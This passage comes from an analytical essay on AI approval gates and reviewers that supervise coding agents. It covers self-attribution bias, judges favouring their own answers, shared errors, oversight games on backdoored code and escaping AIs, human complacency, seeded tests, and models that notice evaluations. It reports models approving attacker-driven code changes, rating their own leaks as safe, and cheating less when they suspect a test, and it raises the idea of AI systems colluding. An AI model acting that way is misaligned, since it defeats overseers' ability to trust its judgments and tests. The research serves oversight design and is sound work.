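The study closest to the work of an approval gate is *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Anthropic and MATS, a training programme for AI safety research. The researchers asked ten models to rate the same actions both in a fresh conversation and in the conversation where the model had just taken the action.

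Models rated an action as safer and more correct when they had just taken it than when they saw it in a fresh conversation. In one setting, they were five times as likely to approve a code change that followed an attacker's hidden instructions if they had just made the change. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh conversation, but 0 after leaking it. The ratings also became worse at distinguishing working code from faulty code. In a fresh conversation, models rated working code above faulty code in 99 percent of pairs, compared with 89 percent when the model rated its code in the same response in which it wrote it. More reasoning did not consistently help.

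The bias came mainly from the structure of the conversation. Telling a model that it had written something did not alone produce the bias. The bias was strongest when the model had actually produced the action, so tests that use ready-made examples can miss it and make a self-checking agent look more reliable than it is.

The worst arrangement is for an agent to judge its own work, as when it reviews its own code before declaring the job done. Auto mode and Codex's Auto-review avoid this by giving the decision to a separate reviewer. A separate reviewer can still be lenient, though, because the AI analysts in the Hugging Face investigation adopted the viewpoint of agents whose conversations they had never been part of.

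Other studies have asked whether models prefer their own answers when they compare several. This is harder to measure, because a good model may prefer its own answers for the sound reason that they are better. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) criticises earlier work for mixing up the two. Newer studies try to separate them, with differing results:

- In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), models ranked one another's medical answers. Every judge favoured its own, placing it on average 1.22 positions higher than the other judges placed the same answer. The quality of the answers did not explain this, and judges whose answers were among the weakest did it too.
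- *PRIMEAPE* (2026) subtracted both human preferences and those of six unrelated judges. Most judges still favoured models from their own family.
- *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested models that handle images as well as text. All of them favoured their own output, and in one family, nine of twelve pairings of related models also showed a positive bias.
- *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no effect in any of three families after it removed differences in quality and difficulty.

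Self-preference is therefore common, but its size depends on the judge and the method. The evidence that judges favour related models is weaker. Ranking answers is also quite different from deciding whether to allow a command.

Part of this leniency may be shared error. A judge that makes the same mistake as the model it is grading will mark the wrong answer as correct. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that judges overestimated the accuracy of weaker models for this reason, especially models from the same company. In an example from Goel and colleagues, a large Qwen model from Alibaba marked 71 percent of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67 percent of a Llama model's. The Llama model was the more accurate of the two, scoring 51 percent against 41 percent on a multiple-choice version of the test. Across nine judges, models that made similar mistakes to the judge got higher scores,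 even after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy.

Whether the judge favours the agent or shares its mistake makes little difference to the person relying on the verdict, but the remedies differ. A fresh conversation can reduce favouritism but can't correct a mistake the judge would make anyway. Two AI systems might also deliberately cooperate against the people they serve, which would have similar effects but be harder to detect.

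### One company on both sides

Anthropic supplies both the agent and the gate in Claude Code, and OpenAI does the same in Codex. This increases the risk of shared errors, since models from the same company tend to fail on more of the same cases. It also introduces the financial incentive that was missing from the comparison with Tirole's model, because the company earns more when its agents finish more work and may lose customers when its gate interrupts them. In the foundation example, the surveyor would now work for the builder's firm and would have a reason to favor the builder even without a bribe.

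Customers notice false alarms much more easily than misses, so companies are under more commercial pressure to reduce false alarms. A company could respond by making the gate less strict or by having it check fewer actions, which also saves computing power. Either choice can be reasonable, as when Anthropic accepted more misses to make its gate usable. But an outsider can't easily tell how much such a decision was meant to help customers and how much it was meant to increase sales.

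The company also has reasons to be strict. If its agent deletes a customer's database, it gets the blame for both the agent and the gate. Anthropic published the gate's 17 percent miss rate itself, which suggests it isn't trying to hide the gate's weaknesses.

These arguments about incentives don't show that either company has made its gate more lenient. A direct test would give one gate identical actions from its own company's agent and from a rival's, then compare the verdicts. The comparison by Trajectory Labs changed the agent and the gate together, so it can't show whether a gate favors its own company's agent.

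A gate from a separate supplier would weaken the sales motive, but it might have less information about the agent's surroundings. Because Anthropic controls both products, it could have Claude Code send the gate data on whether an upload's destination is public. An outside supplier would have to get that information some other way.

### A different model or a better one?

Using a different model as the intermediary can reduce shared errors, but the available alternatives may understand the work less well. The table applies the formula to three hypothetical intermediaries, each checking an agent that errs 5 percent of the time.

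| Intermediary | Its error rate | Correlation with the agent | Share of agent's errors it misses | Share of correct work it flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 5% | 0.5 | 53% | 2.5% |
| Different model, equally able | 5% | 0.2 | 24% | 4% |
| Different model, weaker | 20% | 0.1 | 37% | 19% |

The equally able model is clearly the best at catching errors. The weaker model errs four times as often as a copy of the agent but still catches more errors than the copy does. However, it wrongly flags almost a fifth of the correct work, which few people would put up with for long. A model with an error rate above about 32 percent would no longer catch more errors than the copy.

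Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, ran a small experiment comparing review by the same model with review by a different one. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of code and text, which contained 150 planted errors. Two reviews by Claude in fresh sessions found 42.7 percent of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by a different model found 56.7 percent. The mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come more from GPT-5.4's ability than from using a different model. The cheapest outside model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work. Song worked alone and had to exclude some sessions with uncertain records, so the exact figures are less reliable than the overall pattern.

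A reviewer's independence is of little use if the reviewer misses too much. In Anthropic's study of planted dangerous commands, the human testers' misses were nearly independent of auto mode's, with a correlation of only about 0.09, but the testers caught too few of the commands to be much help.

Models that are both good and different may also become harder to find. If errors grow more alike as models improve, as both 2025 studies found, the middle row of the table will become more like the top one. A user could then get independence only by choosing a weaker model.

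Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how often oversight would succeed if the overseer were 400 points weaker in general ability than the model it oversees. They measured general ability by ratings on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. To estimate success rates, they had models play four games in which one side tries to get past the other, and rated their play with Elo scores, the system used in chess. A chess player rated 400 points below an opponent can expect to score about one point in eleven.

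| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one hidden enemy in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI from escaping | 9.4% |

The result for Debate has to be compared with chance, because a judge who guessed at random would be right half the time. Success generally fell further as the capability gap grew. The estimates already include chains of oversight where these improve the odds. In such a chain, a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next.

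These percentages are extrapolated from lines fitted to the results, not measured in games played at that gap. The games themselves were less discouraging in one case, Backdoor Code, where even the strongest attackers got past the weakest overseers only about half the time. The attackers were also following instructions to misbehave. An overeager agent that deletes the wrong branch isn't trying to hide anything, so its errors should be easier for a weaker gate to catch than these figures suggest.

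In the Debate game, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters did not. In the Backdoor Code game, greater ability helped attackers more than overseers, mainly because stronger models more often wrote a backdoor that worked. The gap in ability is therefore not all that matters, and changing the overseer's task may help more than changing its model.

One such change is to give the intermediary evidence that the agent lacked when it made its choice, such as Caper's reports of what each command had changed. That evidence can expose a mistaken assumption even if the agent and the gate share it. Fixed rules offer another kind of independence. A rule that forbids deleting remote branches can't take into account what the programmer meant, but it applies however the agent interprets "old".

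## How does an intermediary change the way people supervise?

People check less when they believe a machine is checking too. Whether an intermediary still makes them safer depends mainly on how carefully they checked before. A user who approved nearly everything loses little by relying on a good intermediary, but a very careful reviewer can end up less safe. Much of the evidence comes from psychologists who study aviation, where people supervised imperfect machines long before AI agents existed.

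### Complacency

Complacency is the drop in a person's own checking when they believe a machine is checking. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the research on it in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. The classic experiment, by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh in 1993, used a simple flight simulator. Participants had to keep the aircraft on target and manage its fuel by hand, while an automated system watched the engine gauges and corrected malfunctions. The system missed some malfunctions, which participants had to spot and correct themselves.

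For some participants, the system caught a constant share of malfunctions, either 87.5 or about 56 percent. For the others, it switched between those two rates every ten minutes, so average reliability was the same in both groups. Among participants who also had other work to do, those with the variable system caught 82 percent of the malfunctions it missed, while those with the constant system caught only 33 percent. Other participants, who only had to watch the gauges, caught nearly all of the missed malfunctions with either system. The failures were easy to see, but busy participants with a constant system had stopped looking for them.

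Both conditions apply to someone who uses an approval gate. People install a gate so that they can do something else, and a good gate is consistent, as auto mode was in Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers. Consistency makes a gate a better reviewer, but it may also make the person relying on it less watchful. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in experts as well as beginners, and simple practice did not overcome it.

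Checking a very reliable machine less often can be reasonable, because it frees attention for other things. It becomes a mistake when people check less often than the machine's miss rate warrants, and people who supervise through an intermediary rarely know that rate.

### Silence and alarms

Trusting a monitor's silence and obeying its alarms are separate habits, which the engineering psychologist Joachim Meyer called reliance and compliance. His meaning of reliance is narrower than Lee and See's. A programmer relies on a gate by not checking the actions it allows, and complies with it by giving up an action it blocks.

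People rely less on a monitor's silence after noticing that it misses problems, and comply less with its alarms after noticing false ones. In an experiment by Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007), misses reduced only reliance, while false alarms reduced both reliance and compliance, apparently because they made the monitor seem bad in general.

A programmer rarely sees the harmful actions that an approval gate misses, and so mostly learns from daily use that its blocks are mistakes. This matters most when auto mode hands a decision back after repeated blocks. The programmer may then have only one chance to stop a harmful action, after weeks in which nearly every block was wrong. False alarms might also lead some people to check the allowed actions more closely, as the 2007 result suggests, but switching the gate off takes less effort.

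Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, draw a related distinction between automation bias, which is following wrong advice, and complacency, which is failing to notice that advice is missing. A reporter can cause automation bias by giving wrong advice, as the monitor did when it declared an agent innocent of faking timers, and complacency by leaving something out, such as a deleted branch.

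### One faulty aid among several

Someone who supervises several agents, or several functions of one intermediary, also has to keep their trust in each one separate. Lopez et al. (2022), in *Enhancing component specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*, give the example of a car whose adaptive cruise control fails. A driver with component-specific trust loses trust only in the cruise control, while a driver with system-wide trust also loses trust in the car's other automated features, which still work.

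In *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, Keller and Rice had 36 people fly a simulated drone while monitoring two gauges, each with its own automated aid. The aids differed in reliability, but participants did not judge them separately. In *System-wide versus component-specific trust using multiple aids* (2009), Keller and Rice paired a perfect aid with an unreliable one, and people again tended to treat the two as a single unit.

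*Using System-Wide Trust Theory to Reveal the Contagion Effects* (Geels-Blair, Rice and Schwark, 2013) examines how the effects of misses and false alarms spread. *Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* (Tunstall, Geels-Blair and Rice, 2013) reports a closely related experiment in which people had eight gauges, each with its own aid. Seven aids were always right and one was right 70 percent of the time. The faulty aid lowered trust in the seven perfect ones, whether its errors were misses or false alarms. False alarms did more damage, reducing both compliance with the good aids and reliance on them.

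If all eight aids gave the same number of recommendations, together they were right about 96 percent of the time. A person who applied that figure to every aid would trust seven of them slightly too little and, more dangerously, trust the eighth far too much.

These participants could at least see which aid had failed, because each aid had its own gauge. People who see their agents only through an intermediary have less evidence of which agent failed. Suppose a reporter covers eight coding agents and keeps raising false alarms about one of them, perhaps because that agent works on unusual code. The reader may start to skim the reports on all eight, and may blame the agent for the reporter's mistakes or the reporter for the agent's. Spillover could also lead readers to trust a bad agent, if the reporter describes it in the same competent prose as the good ones. Nobody in these experiments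 worked with language models, so this is an extrapolation. It suggests that a reporter should at least show readers a separate record of past errors for each agent, so that they have some basis for telling the agents apart.

### When an extra layer reduces safety

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, American officials wanted more guards at nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, the political scientist Scott Sagan (2004) warned that extra guards could make the sites less secure, for three reasons that apply to safety layers more broadly. The first is that an added component can bring down the others, as when a spare jet engine catches fire and destroys the aircraft. The correlated errors discussed in the previous section are a related but milder problem. The other two reasons concern how people behave when they know that a backup exists.

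People such as guards and reviewers may leave the work to others when they know that others are doing the same job, which Sagan calls social shirking. Engineers can ignore this when they calculate the benefit of a spare pump, because a pump doesn't respond to the presence of a backup. *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004), by the design researcher Don Norman, gives the example of NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed apparently because switches had been installed upside down, although more than 100 people had reviewed it. Norman suspected that the error survived partly because there were so many reviewers, but a single crash can't confirm this.

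An AI gate doesn't check less carefully because a person is also checking, so when one person works with one gate, only the person can shirk. But if a company uses a gate, a reporter and two human approvers to supervise the same agents, the humans are back in the situation Sagan describes.

People may also take more risk, which Sagan calls overcompensation. The space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986 after cold weather stiffened both of the rubber O-rings that sealed a joint in its booster rocket. Engineers had warned about the cold the night before. According to Sagan, all four senior managers at the company that made the booster dropped their support for a delay when a NASA official reminded them that there was a second O-ring behind the first. The official inquiry instead stressed pressure to launch, and the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that NASA's procedures had gradually made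 a known risk seem normal.

With AI agents, overcompensation would mean giving them larger jobs or access to live systems because a gate checks their actions. This does not necessarily increase total harm. A gate that catches 89 percent of harmful actions lets through about one in nine, so the agent could attempt about nine times as many harmful actions as it did without checks before total harm returned to its old level. The gain disappears much sooner if the new jobs make each mistake more damaging. Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated Sagan's three mechanisms in *How a System Backfires* and similarly found that overcompensation alone did not make the system less safe, but left it with little margin when a shared failure came. The simulation can only show what follows from its assumptions, which were largely Sagan's.

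Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied to Sagan that the effect of adding guards depends on how strongly people react to one another. In Sagan's model of shirking, a single guard is 75 percent effective, and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn also started at 75 percent but had each additional guard reduce the others' effectiveness by a proportion rather than a fixed amount. The table gives the results, assuming each guard has an independent chance of stopping an attack.

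| Guards | Each added guard subtracts 15 points | Each added guard subtracts 15 percent | Each added guard subtracts 5 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Security collapses at six guards only in the first column, and even there the second guard helps. Bunn thought that column implausible, because many facilities employ large guard forces and their managers evidently don't believe the guards do nothing. He also pointed out that guards may try harder in a larger force. Some American guards said they would probably run from a terrorist attack because they expected to lose, and they might stay if they had a chance of winning.

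Something similar could happen with approval prompts. A programmer who faces two hundred a day may stop reading them, but might read five carefully if a gate handled the rest. Bunn's main conclusion was that theory can't determine where a given site lies on the curve, and that mock attacks could provide the missing data.

### How far attention can fall

For one reviewer and one gate, the calculation is simple. Let *h* be the share of harmful actions that the reviewer catches when working alone, and *g* the share that the gate catches. Once the gate is in place, the reviewer catches a share *k* of whatever it lets through. The pair then misses (1 − *g*)(1 − *k*) of all harmful actions, so it beats the reviewer alone only if:

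*k* > 1 − (1 − *h*) / (1 − *g*)

Suppose a careful reviewer working alone catches 95 percent of harmful actions, and the gate catches 89 percent, as auto mode did with Anthropic's planted commands. The gate then lets through 11 percent. For the pair to miss fewer than the 5 percent the reviewer would miss alone, the reviewer must still catch more than about 55 percent of what gets through.

The table gives this break-even point for other reviewers. The second gate catches 83 percent, which was auto mode's rate on real overeager actions in March 2026. The first reviewer's rate is the average for Anthropic's testers.

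| Reviewer's catch rate alone | Break-even with an 89% gate | Break-even with an 83% gate |
|---|---|---|
| 13.6% | 0% | 0% |
| 89% | 0% | 35% |
| 95% | 55% | 71% |
| 99% | 91% | 94% |

Adding an intermediary improves the result even if a reviewer as inattentive as the average tester then stops checking altogether. For a reviewer who catches 99 percent of problems, however, even a small drop in attention can make the result worse than it was without the intermediary. Sagan's warning therefore applies much more to people who were careful to begin with than to people who were clicking "yes" out of habit.

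The 1993 flight experiment gives a rough idea of how much a careful person's attention might fall. Participants with the constant system caught about 40 percent as many of its misses as those with the variable system. If the 95 percent reviewer's catch rate fell in the same proportion, it would drop to about 38 percent, and the reviewer and intermediary together would catch about 93 percent of harmful actions. That is slightly worse than the reviewer alone, but the reviewer would have far less work. Watching gauges is a different job from reading commands, so the real drop could be larger or smaller.

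The formula assumes that the gate's misses are no harder for the reviewer to catch than other harmful actions. Correlated errors would make them harder to catch, so the reviewer's attention could slip less. If a reviewer at full attention would catch only 80 percent of the gate's misses instead of 95 percent, their catch rate could fall by only 25 points, rather than 40, before reaching the 55 percent limit.

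Reviewers also can't catch what they never look at, so *k* is close to zero for a user who leaves auto mode running and does something else. For that user, the choice is between catching 95 percent and 89 percent of harmful actions, or missing 50 and 110 in every thousand. The two figures in the table apply only if the person keeps reading the agent's work as it goes.

### Help that people use well

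An intermediary can help a person who does keep reading, and the form of the help matters. Amplified oversight means using AI to make people better at supervising AI. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested it at Google DeepMind on a fact-checking task. Human raters judged whether individual sentences in answers from Google's Gemini model were accurate. An AI fact-checker did the same by searching the web, selecting quotations, reasoning about each claim and giving a verdict. It checked each sentence up to 50 times, and its confidence was the share of runs that agreed.

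On all 1,918 sentences, the AI was right 87.7 percent of the time, and a majority vote of the human raters was right 80.6 percent of the time. But on 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62 percent or lower, the human majority was right 71.3 percent of the time and the AI 60.5 percent. Giving those 280 sentences to people and the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3 percent.

Jain and colleagues then gave each of nine separate groups of raters a different form of AI help, while a tenth group worked unaided. The table shows how often individual raters were right on the 280 hard sentences. The 45 percent figure follows from the other numbers but is not in the paper.

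| What the raters received | All hard sentences | AI's verdict was right | AI's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

Only the search results with quotations significantly improved overall accuracy. Raters who also received the AI's reasoning and verdicts did best when the AI was right, but when it was wrong they did much worse than people with no help. Showing a verdict with a confidence score also caused over-reliance, whereas a verdict alone had no clear effect. Search results without selected quotations made almost no difference. Raters who read two opposing AI arguments were right only 64.9 percent of the time. They may have ignored the arguments, which were very long.

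The display included several warnings that the AI could be wrong. In a follow-up experiment, Jain and colleagues also offered raters a bonus equal to an hour's pay for being right at least 80 percent of the time, but this did not reduce over-reliance. Raters relied too much on the AI partly because they received the sentences on which it was least sure, so its reasoning was more likely than usual to mislead them.

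The best form of help also changed with practice. In a later round, unaided raters' accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1 to 82.7 percent. The quotations no longer helped raters on the hard sentences, and the fullest version, with reasoning, verdicts and confidence, made them significantly less accurate than no help. The study's best result, 91.3 percent on the full set, came before that round, from combining the AI with raters who had the quotations. Some of those raters had taken part in earlier experiments, so practice may account for some of the gain.

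Checking a sentence is simpler than judging an agent's command, but the result suggests how a gate should refer a decision to a person. The gate could show which files a command would delete and who last changed them, without adding its own assessment. Similarly, a reporter could give an investigator the relevant passages from a transcript before rating how serious they are. Sending people only the uncertain cases will be harder to copy, because the intermediary's scores must show when it is likely to be wrong. METR's monitors rarely gave a score between the extremes, even when they were wrong.

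### How users' habits change with experience

People who use coding agents develop habits over months, much longer than the few hours a laboratory rater works. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares Claude Code users with different amounts of experience. New users let the agent run without approving individual actions in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users.

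Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something looks wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* puts it less favourably, saying that experienced users grant more freedom but don't intervene much more often. If users were simply becoming complacent, they would interrupt less as they gained experience, so the increase in interruptions is some evidence against that. But a person who approves every action can refuse a bad one at the prompt, so they have less need to interrupt. The extra interruptions may only replace some of those refusals, and many may have been to redirect the agent rather than to prevent harm.

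The growth in automatic approval is also hard to attribute to growing trust alone. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, and *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* notes that some users may have changed the settings to suit preferences they already had. People who never came to trust the agent may have stopped using it before they reached 750 sessions.

Anthropic published these figures in February 2026, a month before it launched auto mode. They come from people who had no gate and knew that nothing else would stop the agent if they didn't. The same figures for auto mode sessions would show whether experienced users still interrupt in 9 percent of turns when they believe a gate is checking the agent's actions.

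## Who checks the intermediary, and where does the checking stop?

People who can't judge an AI intermediary can have someone else check it, but then they have to trust that checker too. The checking can stop only where a person can verify something without relying on another judge, such as the intermediary's answer to a test the person planted, or a rule short enough to read. Neither covers everything, since published tests of auto mode support weaker conclusions than their headline figures suggest, and a fixed rule can't account for what a user meant.

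### Guards for the guards

The Roman poet Juvenal argued that putting a wife under guard was useless because nobody could trust the guards. About five centuries earlier, a character in Plato's *Republic* had called it absurd that a guardian should need a guard. In his Nobel Prize lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, the economist Hurwicz (2007) took up Juvenal's problem. If every guard needs another guard, the chain never ends, and society runs out of guards. Hurwicz was less pessimistic, and described several ways a finite chain can work.

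When the gates are AI systems, a company can add a second to check the first, and a third to check the second, for little more than the cost of computing. But the gates will share some errors. Suppose each gate misses 10 percent of harmful actions, and half of those are actions that every available gate would miss. If the remaining misses are independent, two gates together would miss about 5.3 percent, and a hundred would still miss 5 percent.

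Hurwicz's guards can also watch each other in a circle. One watches the treasure, a second watches the first, a third watches the second, and the first also watches the third. He said this works if being watched makes the guards behave honestly. That may be true of people who fear exposure, but three AI models that all take "old branches" to include the remote ones would approve each other's mistake.

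Elections are another way to end the chain of checkers. Voters can remove supervisors who tolerate corrupt officials, which gives the supervisors a selfish reason to do their job. Users of a gate can similarly switch to a rival product, but they would judge it mostly by its false alarms, which they notice, and hardly at all by its misses. Hurwicz also believed that some people, whom he called intervenors, follow the rules out of conviction and have the power to make others follow them. A developer's safety staff may well be such people, but an outsider would still have to take that on trust.

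His most useful example for AI is a sting operation. Members of an agency took bribes and gave their supervisors a share, and the supervisors passed part of it to their own supervisors. Higher judicial officials set up a sting that led to arrests, probably because it advanced their careers. The officials who arranged the bribe already knew what an honest response would be, so they needed no further guard to judge the agency's behaviour.

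### Paying a monitor to pay attention

*But Who will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman 2010; final version in the *American Economic Review*, 2012) turns the same idea into a contract. Ann owns a restaurant and hires Bob to compare the till with the bills every night, but she has no time to check his work. If she pays him a flat wage, he can skip the counting. If she pays a bonus for finding a mismatch, he can report one without looking.

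Rahman's solution is for Ann to secretly take money from the till on some nights. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on the other nights only if he doesn't. Bob then has to count the money to know which answer will get him paid.

The size of the payments matters. Suppose counting takes Bob $10 worth of effort and Ann takes money one night in ten. If she paid $20 for either correct answer, Bob could earn an average of $18 a night by reporting "no mismatch" every time without counting. If he counted, he would earn $10 after subtracting the value of his effort. Rahman's formula makes each payment inversely proportional to how often that answer is correct. With these figures, Ann pays $11.11 for a correct "no mismatch" and $100 for a correct "mismatch".

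| What Bob does | Average pay | After the cost of his effort |
|---|---|---|
| Counts and reports the truth | $20 | $10 |
| Always reports "no mismatch" | $10 | $10 |
| Always reports "mismatch" | $10 | $10 |

Bob does equally well whether or not he counts, so slightly higher payments would make counting his best choice. If Ann took money only one night in a hundred, however, a correct "mismatch" would have to earn him $1,000. Rahman acknowledges that ever rarer tests require ever larger payments, which may be unrealistic.

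In the fuller version, the supervised worker takes part in the test. An owner employs a worker, Friday, and a monitor, Robinson. The owner usually asks Friday to work but occasionally and secretly asks him to shirk, and pays Robinson only when his report matches the instruction. Robinson can't know the instruction without watching Friday. The scheme is vulnerable to collusion, because Friday can tell Robinson what the owner asked for, and then neither has to make any effort. The owner also loses Friday's output when he asks him to shirk, although a harmless signal, such as a change in the colour of Friday's socks, could replace the shirking.

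These payments, like the bribes in Tirole's model, have no direct equivalent for a deployed AI gate. But Bob's arithmetic does apply in training, when a developer rewards a model for correct verdicts on cases with known answers. If harmful actions are rare and correctly allowing an action earns the same reward as correctly blocking one, a model can score well by allowing everything. The rest of Rahman's scheme is easier to apply to an AI gate, since Ann can learn how carefully Bob works without hiring anyone to watch him.

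### What seeded tests can show

Airports already test people this way. Only the inspector behind an X-ray machine knows whether they are studying the suitcases or daydreaming. Rahman describes how the US Transportation Security Administration superimposes images of bombs on inspectors' screens and has testers try to smuggle weapons through. Police departments have dropped wallets containing marked money near patrol officers to see whether they would hand them in. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, which pays people for small online tasks, mixes images whose quality is already known into the tasks.

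In a seeded test of a gate, testers insert a known harmful command into normal work and prevent it from running even if the gate approves it. In a seeded test of a reporter, they add a transcript with known misconduct to the ones it reviews. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack did something similar when they hid times they already knew and checked their method's estimates against them.

The tester also has to run enough tests. If a gate's miss rate is *m* and the tests are independent:

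chance of no misses in *n* tests = (1 − *m*)ⁿ

A gate that misses 1 percent of harmful commands has a 4.9 percent chance of passing 300 tests without a miss, and a worse gate has a smaller chance. Someone who sees no misses in 300 tests can therefore say, with 95 percent confidence, that the miss rate is below about 1 percent. This upper limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of tests.

| To show that the miss rate is below | Tests needed, with no misses |
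|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Telling a good gate from a bad one takes far fewer tests. In the first section, the good gate missed one harmful action in ten and the bad gate missed five. Twenty seeded harmful commands would usually be enough to tell them apart, because the good gate would miss five or fewer about 99 percent of the time, and the bad gate would do so only about 2 percent of the time.

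Anthropic's figures for auto mode look less precise by this standard. The 17 percent miss rate on real overeager actions means about nine misses in 52, which is compatible with a true rate of roughly 9 to 30 percent. An approval would cut the odds of harm about elevenfold at 9 percent, but only about threefold at 30 percent. In the larger study of planted commands, auto mode missed 116 of 1,053, which gives a range of about 9 to 13 percent if every command was different. The range would be wider if Anthropic reused a short list of commands.

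Reuse is a bigger problem for the prompt-injection test. If all 720 failed attacks were independent, they would support an upper limit of about 0.4 percent on the true success rate. But Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each. If an attack fails in one run of a scenario, it will probably fail in the other nine, so the repetitions add little evidence. In the worst case, the test amounts to 72 independent attempts and supports an upper limit of only about 4 percent. That limit also applies to Claude Code as a whole, not to the gate alone.

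Even a precise result holds only for the kind of case tested. According to Anthropic, the testing firm optimised its attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model not included in the comparison. This made the attacks new to every model tested, but a real attacker could practise against the model in use. A new version of the gate also needs new tests, because the old results came from a different system.

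### When a model suspects a test

A test shows how a system normally behaves only if the system can't tell that it is being tested. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that in 96 percent of cases in one of its tests, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) presents this result as part of a wider trend. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), concludes that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than AISI expected.

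A model can behave better when it suspects it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task on which it often cheated, then added a line to the prompt stating that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 percent, compared with a drop from 57 to 53 percent for the previous version, Fable 5.1. The result comes from a couple of days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

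It can also make a model behave worse. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study in which models respected warnings less often in tests than in comparable real use. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the gap was 10 to 37 percentage points for all six models. Models respected the warning in 61 percent of attempts where they guessed the test's purpose correctly, but in only 23 percent where they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions, presumably because they took the warning for an attack. The researchers caution that they could match tests to real cases only approximately. The test was still useful for comparing models, because those that scored better in it also tended to do better in real use.

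Developers don't always measure how much a model's suspicion that it is being tested changes the results. In Anthropic's automated audits of Mythos 5.2, a judge model with access to readings of the audited model's internal state found that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how far this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The 43 percent figure also comes from an AI judge, so somebody has to check it too.

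These studies tested models doing tasks, not acting as gates, but a gate that is stricter in cases it treats as likely tests would perform better in testing than in real use. Suppose a gate catches every harmful command in those cases and 70 percent in all others. If it treats 80 percent of seeded cases but only 10 percent of real ones as likely tests, it will miss 6 percent of the seeded commands and 27 percent of the real ones. More tests of the same kind would make the 6 percent estimate more precise without bringing it closer to 27 percent.

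Testers can reduce this problem by planting tests in real work instead of building artificial scenarios. In the OpenAI study, models voiced suspicion in 57 to 84 percent of test cases but in only 5 to 24 percent of real ones, Infobae reports. Even when a test uses real conversations, OpenAI found that models can spot the simulation from inconsistencies in the simulated tools' responses. Auto mode's gate never reads those responses, so it has fewer clues than an agent would. But it reads the user's messages, and a command to wipe a database stands out in a session about fonts. A clumsy test can therefore reveal its own answer without anyone disclosing it, unlike in Rahman's example, where Friday had to tell Robinson the secret instruction.

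### Ending the chain in something simpler than an AI

Hurwicz's simplest solution needs no guard. Some car parks, for example, have devices that slash the tyres of anyone who leaves by the wrong exit. The equivalent for an AI agent is withholding a permission. If the programmer's server refuses all requests from the agent's account to delete remote branches, those branches will remain even if the agent misreads "old branches" and the gate approves the command. The programmer still relies on the server's software and on whoever set the permission, but can test the rule by using the agent's account to try to delete a remote branch.

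In Claude Code, a deny rule in the permission settings applies before the gate is involved, so no model has to interpret the situation. Auto mode's hard rules, such as the one against sending private data outside, depend on the gate, which is a language model and first has to recognise that an action falls under the rule. These hard rules still protect against a user who gives permission too freely, but they can fail if the gate misreads the action.

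People can also write bad rules. According to Anthropic, by June 2026 about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written at least one rule allowing shell commands, and many of these rules were broad enough to cover any "python" command. Auto mode suspends such rules, but they take effect again when the user switches to another mode.

A rule can take more of the situation into account if it has reliable facts to work with. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents*, propose that an agent fill in a structured form before each action, stating its purpose, the tool, the items affected, the destination and the risk. Ordinary software on the server then compares the form with facts that the agent did not supply, such as the user's recorded request, the current policy and the contents of the command. For quantities, the check is:

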